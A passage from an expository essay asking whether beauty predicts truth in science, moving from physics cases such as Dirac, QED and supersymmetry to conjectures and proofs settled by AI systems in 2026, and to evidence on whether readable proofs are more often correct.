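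Even the figure of 20 amino acids was less certain than it looked. Roth recounts that Gamow cut a list of 25 to the first 20 to fit his diamond code, and that Watson and Crick's own list, which proved correct, came from a mixture of intuition and luck. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (Searls, 2010) adds that comma-free codes, though wrong as biology, later became important in computer science.

### Ugly and right

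Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, worked even though Dirac found it ugly. Dirac's equation gives the strength of the electron's magnetism as exactly 2 in suitable units, but experimenters in 1947 measured about 2.002. Quantum electrodynamics explains the difference, although its original calculations produced infinite masses and charges, which physicists had to replace with measured values, a procedure called renormalisation. In 1950 Dirac told the physicist Freeman Dyson that he might have thought the new ideas correct "if they had not been so ugly".

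McAllister reports that the theory already agreed with measurements to within a few parts per million by then. The agreement is now about one part in a trillion for the electron's magnetism. This case counts for more than most because Dirac made his judgement before most of the evidence came in.

Fu, in *Beauty Leads to Truth*, interprets Dirac's complaint as a worry that the theory contradicted itself, and notes that Richard Feynman, one of its creators, shared this worry and called renormalisation "a dippy process". Fu thinks one version of the link between beauty and truth survives, which is that an inconsistent theory cannot be true. Weinberg, for instance, dropped his own variant of quantum mechanics because it would have allowed instantaneous signals, which relativity forbids. But consistency is a much weaker demand than beauty. The comma-free code was consistent but wrong, and quantum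 electrodynamics made extremely accurate predictions while its consistency was still in doubt.

Kepler replaced circular planetary orbits with ellipses, which are less symmetrical and so less beautiful. The Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity, still has critics. Branahl quotes a 2002 lecture in which Stephen Hawking called it "ugly and ad hoc", partly because it depends on 24 numbers that physicists can only measure, not derive from the theory. Experiments have confirmed its predictions for half a century, and nobody has found a simpler theory that does as well.

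Crick later suggested that the real genetic code was a "frozen accident". In his view, the first cells happened to assign triplets to amino acids in a certain way, and any later change would have damaged too many proteins at once. Hayes, in *Ode to the Code*, says that people have always resisted this idea because it makes the key to life seem arbitrary. They may be partly right. Some bacteria and protozoa use slightly different codes, which suggests that evolution can still change the assignments.

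### The missing failures

Theories that were both ugly and wrong rarely enter the history books, because most go unpublished or uncited. Werner Heisenberg's attempt at a single equation for all matter is an exception. McAllister quotes a 1967 letter in which Dirac rejected the theory's basic equation as not beautiful enough to be fundamental. The theory failed, so Dirac's taste served him well here, but we know of the case only because both men were famous.

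Because of this gap, we can't estimate a success rate from famous examples. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 50 are right. Suppose also that beauty has nothing to do with truth, so 40% of the right theories and 40% of the wrong ones are beautiful. Historians remember all the right theories, a few of the beautiful wrong ones, and none of the ugly wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Wrong and remembered |
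|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 20 | 380 | 10 |
| Ugly | 30 | 570 | 0 |

Among the remembered theories, 20 of the 30 beautiful ones were right, a success rate of 67%, when the true rate is 5%. An admirer of beauty could cite this as strong support, but a critic could point out that all the remembered ugly theories were right. The remembered theories give a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which would make beauty evidence against a theory. The true ratio is 1, which means beauty is not evidence either way.

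Hindsight distorts the groups further, because people come to admire theories that have succeeded. Branahl argues that physicists mostly feel a theory's elegance after the theory has proved its worth. Dirac said in 1980, after six decades of successful tests, that he would keep general relativity even if an observation contradicted it. Einstein called the theory incomparably beautiful in a letter of November 1915, before the eclipse measurements, but he already knew that it explained Mercury's orbit. A fair count would cover every theory in a field and use only judgements written down before the decisive test, but historians have no list of such judgements.

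### Naturalness and the missing superpartners

Particle physicists did make one large bet of this kind in advance. The Higgs boson is a particle connected with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Its own mass is a puzzle, because quantum fluctuations should make it larger by a factor of 10¹⁴, according to a passage by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder that Butterfield quotes. Physicists can subtract another number to get the right mass, but that number has to match the fluctuations' contribution in its first fourteen digits and differ in the fifteenth.

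Many physicists find such a coincidence unacceptable and call a theory *natural* if it doesn't depend on one. Butterfield illustrates the problem with a small number that is the difference between two large ones. For example, 1,000,000.000001 minus 1,000,000 is one millionth. If the first number were larger by one part in a million, the difference would be about a million times as large.

Supersymmetry promised to make the Higgs mass natural. It gives every known particle a partner, called a superpartner, whose fluctuations contribute with the opposite sign, so that the largest contributions cancel without any adjustment. The cancellation would be complete if the partners had equal masses. Experiments had already ruled out superpartners that light, so they had to be heavier, and what remains after the cancellation grows roughly with the square of their mass. For the theory to stay natural,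 the superpartners could not be much heavier than the Higgs boson. In 2001 the physicist Gordon Kane wrote that their masses could not be very much larger than that of the Z boson, which is 91 GeV. (A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.)

Similar reasoning had succeeded before. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used a tiny difference in mass between two particles to estimate the mass of the then-undiscovered charm quark, whose effects had to cancel those of another quark. Experimenters found the charm quark within months, with about the mass they had estimated.

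The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, with a mass of 125 GeV, but has found no superpartners. In the simplest models, its data from 2015 to 2018 rule out a partner of the gluon, the particle that carries the strong nuclear force, up to about 2,300 GeV. The limit for the top quark's partner, which matters most for the Higgs mass, is about 1,300 GeV, or fourteen times the mass of the Z boson. Lighter superpartners could still exist if they decay in ways that are hard to detect.

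These results do not refute supersymmetry, because superpartners could be too heavy for the LHC to produce. But then the Higgs mass would again need delicate adjustment, and supersymmetry would lose one of its main attractions. Branahl also gives a Bayesian reason for doubt. Supersymmetry can have up to 105 adjustable parameters, so it allows many outcomes. If four-fifths of the possibilities physicists had thought plausible would have produced visible superpartners, finding none divides the odds on the theory by five. Branahl calls supersymmetry "probably falsified".

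### What the critics and defenders claim

In her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, Hossenfelder argues that the search for beauty has led fundamental physics astray. Calling the Higgs mass an improbable coincidence requires a probability for each value it might have had, and we can't observe those probabilities because we have only one universe. Bayesian arguments for simplicity face the same difficulty when nobody knows beforehand which values are plausible. Butterfield agrees with her on this point and adds an older example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe rejected the idea that the Earth circles the Sun partly because the stars would then have to be so far away that it offended his sense of proportion. The nearest star is in fact almost 30,000 times as far away as Saturn, the most distant planet he knew.

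Branahl complains that physicists keep changing what they mean by simplicity. Murray Gell-Mann's 1964 quark theory reduced hundreds of particles to three building blocks and based them on a single symmetry, so it was simple in both its objects and its principles. Later theories could not be simple in both ways. Supersymmetry adds one principle but doubles the number of particles, and a unified theory based on the symmetry group SO(10) has 45 force carriers where the Standard Model has 12. Such theories can look simple to supporters who count principles and extravagant to critics who count particles.

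Butterfield thinks that Hossenfelder makes physicists sound more naive than they are. In his view, those who appeal to beauty know that it is fallible and depends on history, and they use it only as a rule of thumb. He also argues that supersymmetry is worth studying as a tool for understanding quantum theories, even if it does not describe nature. String theorists, who try to unite gravity with the other forces, now rely mostly on technical arguments, he says. He adds that physics may be stuck simply because the next tests need impossibly large machines. These arguments defend beauty as a reason to pursue a theory, but not as a reason to believe it.

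The philosopher Sorin Bangu goes further in a 2006 paper that Fu quotes. During the crisis in quantum theory in the 1920s, neither existing ideas nor experiments offered much guidance. Dirac improved the mathematics in whatever direction seemed beautiful and then looked for a physical meaning, which Bangu says worked more often than not. But Bangu's cases come from a period when experimenters could soon check the results. Experimenters found the positron four years after Dirac's equation, whereas the LHC began its search for superpartners more than thirty years after physicists had proposed supersymmetry.

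Another philosopher, Richard Dawid, argues that theories can earn trust without new data, which he calls non-empirical theory assessment. He offers three arguments, mainly with string theory in mind. If capable people search for alternatives to a theory for a long time and find none, there may be few to find. A theory also gains support if it explains things that nobody built it to explain. Both signs count for more if earlier theories in the same field had them and later passed experimental tests, as the Standard Model did when physicists found the Higgs boson.

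Supersymmetry is a difficult case for Dawid because no experiment has confirmed it, despite the unexpected benefits Branahl lists. It can supply a particle for dark matter, it makes the strengths of three forces converge at high energy, and it arises naturally in string theory. The comma-free code also had an unexpected benefit, since a rule for finding the right triplets turned out to give the number of amino acids. Hossenfelder objects that what counts as unexpected depends on who is surprised. To support his appeal to earlier successes, Dawid would also need to count the failures that showed the same signs, and those are the most likely to be missing.

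### How success trains taste

McAllister suggests that a scientific community comes to value a property of theories, such as symmetry or the use of mechanical models, in proportion to the success of the theories that have had it. This process, which he calls the *aesthetic induction*, happens mostly without anyone noticing. It means that scientists' taste contains information about what has worked.

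Scientists' taste in theories changes slowly because it depends on a property's whole record of success. Suppose nine theories with a certain property have succeeded and the tenth fails. The property's success rate falls only from 100% to 90%, so scientists go on liking it, although the failure may be the first sign that the field has moved on to a different kind of problem. Fashion adds to the delay, because a community that likes a property will propose and adopt more theories that have it. A successful theory of a new kind looks ugly at first, then becomes more appealing as its successes accumulate. Something like this happened to renormalisation after Kenneth Wilson showed in the 1970s how it describes the way a theory's constants change with scale.

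Nineteenth-century physicists developed a taste for mechanical explanations because treating heat and sound as the motion of matter had worked very well. By 1884 Kelvin was saying that the test of understanding a subject was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. To explain electricity and magnetism, physicists devised ever more elaborate arrangements of wheels, rods and springs. James Clerk Maxwell, who had built such models himself, eventually set them aside and kept only the equations. Most physicists did the same when they saw that the models were hindering their work.

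Ivanova doubts that exposure to success is enough to explain taste. The Standard Model has been successful for decades, but physicists have not come to love its complexity, and most still want a simpler, unified theory. She also cites experiments in which people who repeatedly saw bad paintings did not come to like them more. So some preferences, such as the one for unity, may not change with the evidence as McAllister describes, which would make them a weaker guide to what works.

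If some kind of beauty does go with success, the aesthetic induction should eventually lead scientists to it, but McAllister himself saw little evidence in 1996 that this had happened in any branch of science. According to Fu, McAllister thought the method could do no harm. Fu disagrees, because a community can spend decades on the wrong theories.

Weinberg compared a physicist's sense of beauty to that of a horse trainer who calls a horse beautiful because it is the kind that wins races. Melo's *Elegance of fundamental laws of physics* cites this comparison in defence of beauty, but it also shows that good taste requires feedback. A trainer sees horses race every week and learns quickly when his judgment is wrong. Particle physicists formed much of their taste on theories that experiments had confirmed by the early 1980s, and experiments have not confirmed any theory they have since proposed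 to replace the Standard Model.

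## Do beautiful conjectures in mathematics turn out to be true?

Mathematics gives a cleaner test of taste than physics, because a proof settles a conjecture for good. Mathematicians also often say publicly which answer they expect, years before anyone knows it. In 2026 AI systems settled enough famous conjectures for us to compare many of these expectations with the answers.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

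A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, because each of the $n^2$ entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how far better methods can lower the exponent 3. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) defines ω as the greatest lower bound of all numbers ρ for which some method needs at most a constant times $n^\rho$ arithmetic operations. ω is at least 2, because writing down the answer takes $n^2$ steps.

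For a long time people assumed that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, was 3. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. The entries of a two-by-two matrix can themselves be matrices, so the saving grows with size. Each time the size *n* of the matrices doubles, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, which brings the exponent down to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81. For *n* = 1,024, or ten doublings, Strassen's method takes about 282 million multiplications and the textbook method 1.07 billion.

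Many researchers came to expect that the true exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. In 2021 Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* quoted the computer scientist Chris Umans as saying, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." He added that it was hard to tell scientific thinking from wishful thinking. But when a colleague asked Strassen whether an exponent of 2 was possible, he answered "no, no, no, no, no".

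Mathematicians had reasons besides beauty to expect that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is 2. The best known upper bound kept falling, though only from 2.376 to 2.371 between 1990 and 2024. Nobody could rule out 2, because the known lower bounds on the work exceed $n^2$ only by a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent. In 2005 Umans and three colleagues proposed two conjectures about other mathematical objects, either of which would have implied that ω is 2.

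On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that ω is exactly 9/4, so both of the 2005 conjectures are false. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that, according to OpenAI's paper, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices of any size takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For million-by-million matrices that is about 16 trillion, or 16 for every entry in the answer.

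### How the proof works and who has checked it

One half of the result is the upper bound, a proof that some method reaches 9/4, which OpenAI had already released on 2 October. The proof relies on a fast way to multiply polynomials. If two polynomials have 100 coefficients each, the textbook method takes 10,000 multiplications. But their product has only 199 coefficients, so its values at 199 points determine it. One can evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the 199 pairs of values and work back to the coefficients. The proof packs many small matrix multiplications into polynomial multiplications of this kind.

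Several researchers soon found their own proofs of the upper bound. OpenAI's proof covered the complex numbers, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it to every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. OpenAI's proof was also non-constructive, showing that fast methods exist without giving one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit identity that, like Strassen's, one can apply repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. Amanov and colleagues also proved that the ingredients of the October argument could never give an exponent below 9/4, but in October it was still possible that a different technique would reach 2.

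The November paper ruled out that possibility with a proof by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The paper and its companions prove that such networks cannot be compressed that far.

OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a proof assistant. According to Maier, the formal version allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, counts each as one step, and states that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. Unlike the paper, it doesn't cover division or the exact limit of $n^{9/4}/2$. Division hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing it doesn't change ω, at least over infinite fields. Go Check Yourself reported on 5 December, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (2026), that it had independently rebuilt the whole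 Lean proof and that two separate checking programs had accepted it.

### Is 9/4 beautiful too?

The new answer is attractive too. The lower bound assigns each multiplication problem a number that behaves like a distance. In Maier's account, the three indices in matrix multiplication form a triangle, and the decisive case is a tripod with equal arms, which gives exactly 9/4.

The number also belongs to a pattern. Suppose the matrices are not square, and we multiply an *n*-by-$n^k$ matrix by an $n^k$-by-*n* matrix. The answer still has $n^2$ entries. Amanov and colleagues show that the exponent is exactly 2 when *k* is at most 1/2, and that for larger *k* it is at most

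$$1 + k + \frac{1}{4k}$$

This formula gives 2 at *k* = 1/2, about 2.02 at *k* = 0.6, and 9/4 at *k* = 1, where the matrices are square. So what Umans hoped for is true of matrices that are thin enough, and the exponent then rises smoothly as *k* increases.

Few people would have called 9/4 the beautiful answer in 2021, before they had seen the triangle or the formula, though someone who knows all this may well find it more satisfying than 2. If people would have found 2 beautiful then and find 9/4 beautiful now, beauty was no reason to prefer either answer. Only the judgement people made in advance tests their taste, and in this case it was wrong.

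### The best way to arrange dots

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which form 8 such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. With many dots, a finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, each dot away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1 instead of 4. Four of them are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. A large grid then has about 6*n* pairs instead of 2*n*.

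Erdős chose the spacing carefully so that the number of pairs grew slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any ε greater than 0, the number of pairs would stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once *n* was large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. It built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space, with symmetries that put many pairs of points at the same distance, and then mapped it to the plane. For some fixed $\delta > 0$, this gives sets of $n$ points with more than $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for arbitrarily large $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction.

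Most experts had agreed with Erdős and had spent more effort trying to prove his conjecture than trying to refute it. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks their belief in it held the field back. In her view, the experts who later examined the AI's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Eighty years without a better arrangement was therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seemed, since experts had failed to find a counterexample partly because they believed the conjecture.

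It is hard to say how much beauty contributed to that belief. Several experts said a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need new ideas that are useful elsewhere. That is a reason to hope a conjecture is true and to try to prove it, but it does not make the conjecture more likely. Experts also called the AI's method "elegant", so here, too, people found elegance in the answer they had not expected.

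### Patterns that stopped

Leonhard Euler's conjecture of 1769 rested on an analogy. Two squares can add up to a square, as in $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Two cubes never add up to a cube, but three can, as in $3^3 + 4^3 + 5^3 = 6^3$. Euler guessed that the pattern continues, so that it takes at least four fourth powers to make a fourth power, five fifth powers to make a fifth, and so on. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for exceptions among the fifth powers and found one with only four terms:

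$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

In 1988 Noam Elkies published an exception for fourth powers, in which the numbers have seven or eight digits:

$$2682440^4 + 15365639^4 + 18796760^4 = 20615673^4$$

Euler conjectured that, for n greater than 2, at least n positive nth powers are needed to add up to another nth power. The rule was neat, but it had almost no evidence behind it. Nobody found four fourth powers that add up to a fourth power until 1911, and the counterexamples were too large for anyone to find by hand.

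In 1933 Karol Borsuk asked whether every shape in *d* dimensions can be cut into *d* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. The answer is yes in two and three dimensions, which people can picture, but in 1993 Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed that it is no in 1,325 dimensions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-written papers on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes a proof that the answer is already no in nine dimensions.

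Franz Mertens had much more data for his conjecture of 1897. Give each whole number a score of 0 if a prime divides it more than once. Otherwise, give it +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The scores of the numbers from 1 to 10 are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. Let $M(x)$ be the total up to *x*. Mertens calculated it up to 10,000 and conjectured that

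$$|M(x)| < \sqrt{x} \quad \text{for every } x > 1$$

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. They did not find a specific counterexample, and later calculations checking numbers up to $10^{16}$ have not found one either.

The scores look random, so it would have been better to compare them with tosses of a fair coin, counting heads as +1 and tails as −1. After *x* tosses the total is usually around $\sqrt{x}$ in size, but if the tosses continue forever, it will exceed any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{x}$ again and again. The comparison therefore counts against Mertens's neat inequality and supports the less tidy claim that, for every ε greater than 0, $|M(x)|$ stays below $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ once *x* is large enough. That claim is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven.

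### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the spacing of the prime numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood zeros, all of them lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros in this strip all lie on its centre line, at 1/2.

An OpenAI model made the first great advance in the autumn of 2026. It proved that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8, as *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains. By symmetry, none lie to the left of 1/8, so the proof excluded a quarter of the strip. People had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver. The proof also implies that the usual estimate for the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most about $x^{7/8}$. Human experts worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens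 Now?* (2026).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he produced with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof lowers the limit on the error in the estimated number of primes below $x$ to about $\sqrt{x}$. For the primes below $10^{20}$, the limit falls from about $3 \times 10^{17}$ to about $10^{10}$. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof has passed several independent checks, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. This beautiful conjecture is therefore true, but we don't yet know whether there is a beautiful explanation for it.

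Mathematicians had several reasons to believe it before then:

| Kind of reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerical | The first 12 trillion zeros all lie on the line |
| Partial proof | In 1989 Brian Conrey showed that at least two-fifths of all the zeros do |
| Analogy with a solved problem | André Weil in the 1940s and Pierre Deligne in 1974 proved counterparts for equations over finite number systems |
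| Analogy with chance | A sum of random scores would behave as the hypothesis requires |

The 12 trillion cases checked for the Riemann hypothesis are weaker evidence than that number suggests. The usual estimate for the number of primes below *x* is slightly too high for every *x* that anyone has checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such *x* is probably near $10^{316}$. Weil and Deligne's theorems probably deserved more weight than the numerical evidence, because their proofs explain why a closely related statement is true.

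Littlewood thought the Riemann hypothesis was false. He wrote in 1962 that there was no evidence for it, unless one counted how nice it would be. The hypothesis is still unproven. If it is true, anyone who trusted its niceness was right, but this would tell us little about how reliable beauty is on its own, because believers in 1962 also had Weil's theorem and many calculated zeros as evidence.

The Unique Games Conjecture makes a stronger case for elegance. Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 that a particular kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that, if the conjecture were true, a single standard algorithm would give the best approximation that any efficient method can achieve for a very large family of problems. This unity was much of the conjecture's appeal, but experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, partly because a 2010 algorithm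 solved the puzzles faster than many had expected. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in October 2026, so elegance had pointed to the right answer while the other evidence was divided.

### How often conjectures fail

Famous cases can suggest almost any success rate, as they did in physics. In an essay on AI and mathematics, Alberto Romero writes that in July 2026 AI systems refuted three conjectures that were between 30 and 153 years old, and proved only one. Anyone who followed the news that month might have concluded that old conjectures are usually false, or that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

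*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or humans with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In October alone, OpenAI released papers on 372 problems. Leech and colleagues report that most of the results were general proofs, which can confirm or refute a conjecture, and that only 78 (21%) were counterexamples.

The 21% figure for counterexamples does not imply that about four in five famous conjectures are true, because a conjecture can be refuted without a counterexample. Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture without producing one, and the proof that ω is 9/4 refuted a widely held expectation with a general argument. A counterexample may also confirm what most experts already thought, so the figure does not measure how often their expectations were wrong.

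The figure also can't show whether beautiful conjectures are more likely to be true, because it doesn't separate them from plain ones, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires data on both. The solved problems may not be typical either. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and conjectures that are false for complicated reasons may be more common among the rest.

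*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* offers some evidence that mathematicians have a good sense of what is true. When a published proof is found to be flawed, the claim it was meant to prove usually turns out to be true anyway. But people have normally tested examples and compared a claim with known results before they try to prove it, so their sense that it is true draws on those checks as well as on its beauty.

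To separate beauty from these other reasons, someone would have to ask mathematicians about open problems. David Wells's survey of beauty covered only proven theorems. A similar survey could ask how beautiful each conjecture is, how probable it seems and what evidence supports it. AI systems now settle famous problems within months, so researchers would soon learn which of the conjectures are true.

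## Is an elegant proof more likely to be correct?

Mathematicians have to guess whether a conjecture is true, but they can check a proof. Checking is slow and even careful readers miss mistakes, so it would save a lot of work if a proof's elegance showed that it was sound. Two AI proofs from 2026 are both correct, but experts admired one and disliked the other.

### A proof for "The Book"

Erdős problem 1196 is about *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive but {3, 6} is not. Erdős gave each primitive set *A* a score:

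$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}$$

The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no other primitive set of numbers above 1 scores higher. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues had conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least *x*, the upper limit on its score approaches 1 as *x* grows. The lowest limit anyone had proved was Lichtman's, about 1.399.

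In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, later expressed its idea more clearly. In their version, a chain of numbers starts at 1 and grows through repeated multiplication by random factors, for example 1, 2, 4, 12. Each number in the chain divides all the later ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the chain reaches each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain reaches every large number *a* with a probability very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), the set's score cannot be much more than 1.

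The hard part is finding a rule for choosing the factors. Earlier work implicitly used a rule that, read backwards, always divides a number by its largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. Under this rule, the chain reaches some numbers with only about 56% of the required probability, which gives a limit of 1.78. Lichtman had to refine the argument to reach 1.399.

The model's proof used the von Mangoldt function Λ(*q*), which equals log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p* and 0 otherwise. The new rule, again read backwards, takes *n* to *n*/*q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*. From 12, the process divides by 3 with probability 44%, and by 2 or by 4 with probability 28% each. The process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the current number. It reaches large numbers with almost exactly the required probability, which proves the conjecture.

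In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and the mathematician Terence Tao then shortened it. But Lichtman admired the argument itself. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes him calling it a "Book Proof", a reference to the book in which, Erdős used to say, God keeps the most elegant proofs.

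### The attractive first move

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on problem 1196 "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Their taste may have been partly to blame. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, the physicist Chad Orzel describes a lecture in which the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava discussed what Orzel is fairly sure was this problem. Srivastava said there were two obvious ways to begin. One appeals to mathematicians because it soon leads to clever tricks, but the proof that worked started the other way, which requires some tedious calculation.

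The usual approach relies only on the fact that a primitive set contains at most one number from each chain made by the old rule. Lichtman had shown that other sets with this property can have scores that exceed the conjectured limit by a factor of 1.78, so any proof had to use something more about primitive sets.

This proof is elegant only as a whole, so a search that kept only the most attractive opening moves could have discarded it. The evidence that it is correct comes from the experts who read it and the Lean version written by the company Math Inc., not from its elegance. Lichtman had already read the proof when he called it a Book Proof, so his praise is not separate evidence that it is valid.

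His praise was a better guide to how useful the method would be. Alexeev and colleagues used it to settle several other conjectures and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. One of these conjectures, by William Banks and Greg Martin, had long looked like a master theorem for the whole subject. It was false in its original, neater form, but the new method proves a version that leaves out the prime 2. Many of these proofs needed small ad hoc changes to the chain, because the chain can skip members of a primitive set when it multiplies by a power of a prime.

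### A correct proof that repelled its reader

Srivastava's lecture was mainly about a proof he disliked. He is one of the mathematicians behind *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on research problems. They published ten questions they had answered in their own work, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while people tried AI systems on the questions.

Srivastava contributed problem 4, which concerns polynomials whose roots $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are all real numbers. It measures how crowded the roots are by

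$$\Phi_n(p) = \sum_{i} \Big( \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j} \Big)^2$$

so that $1/\Phi_n$ is large when the roots are far apart. The problem then defines a way to combine two polynomials *p* and *q* of degree *n* into a third, written $p \boxplus_n q$, and asks whether

$$\frac{1}{\Phi_n(p \boxplus_n q)} \geq \frac{1}{\Phi_n(p)} + \frac{1}{\Phi_n(q)}$$

For quadratics, the two sides of the inequality are always equal, and $1/\Phi_2$ is half the square of the gap between the two roots. If the roots of *p* are 3 apart and those of *q* are 4 apart, the roots of the combined polynomial are 5 apart, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Srivastava and his students had proved that the inequality holds for every degree.

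According to Orzel, Srivastava accepted an AI proof of the result as correct but said that it "repulsed" him. His own proof takes one large step, restating the problem in terms of a different kind of object, and the rest then seems inevitable. The AI proof was a series of reasonable steps with no story to connect them. He could see that each step was allowed but not why anyone would take it.

A proof is valid if each step follows from earlier ones, even if the reader can't see the purpose of any step. The lack of a guiding idea is therefore not a sign of error, but it does make errors harder to find, because a reader who has no plan to compare the steps against must check every line with equal care.

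A guiding idea may matter more to people searching for a proof. A comment under Orzel's essay suggests that people prefer elegant approaches partly because they can explore them quickly, and a person loses a lot of time on an approach that fails. This preference is less useful for a machine that can try many approaches quickly.

Machines also write bad proofs easily. When the First Proof team tried AI models on the ten problems, they produced a confident proof of every one, but only two were correct. In the third round (October 2026), the organisers subtracted marks for wrong proofs and gave zero for a blank answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring makes the effort of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. Two or three referees read each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports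 that the best of the five systems, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system called Siege solved three and declined to answer five.

### Easy to read and wrong

The competition solutions that Petrov and colleagues rated allow a larger comparison. They used three proxies for the quality of a single proof rather than rating elegance itself. To measure conciseness, they had a language model shorten each proof as far as it could without changing the argument, then compared the two lengths. Another model compared pairs of solutions to the same problem and judged which needed less calculation and which was easier to follow.

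They found that these ratings correlated only weakly with a model's accuracy, which is the share of problems it solved with a complete justification. But those ratings covered only correct solutions. The same correlations can be calculated for all solutions by using the ratings that include wrong ones. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy across 13 models, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that a less accurate model always rates higher.

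| Quality of the proofs | Correct solutions only | All solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Little calculation | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Ease of following | 0.22 | −0.77 |

With 13 models, most of these correlations could be due to chance, but −0.77 is unlikely to be. When wrong solutions are included, the models that write the most readable proofs tend to be the least accurate. Qwen3.5-397B ranked first for how easy its proofs were to follow and last for accuracy, at 29%. A wrong proof can be easy to follow because it leaves out the hard part.

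These figures compare models, and the judge was a language model, so they do not give a likelihood ratio for individual proofs. A more direct test would compare the readability of correct and incorrect proofs of the same problem by the same model. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that an unchecked AI proof is more likely to be correct if it is readable.

### Sound but inelegant

An inelegant proof is not necessarily suspect either. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

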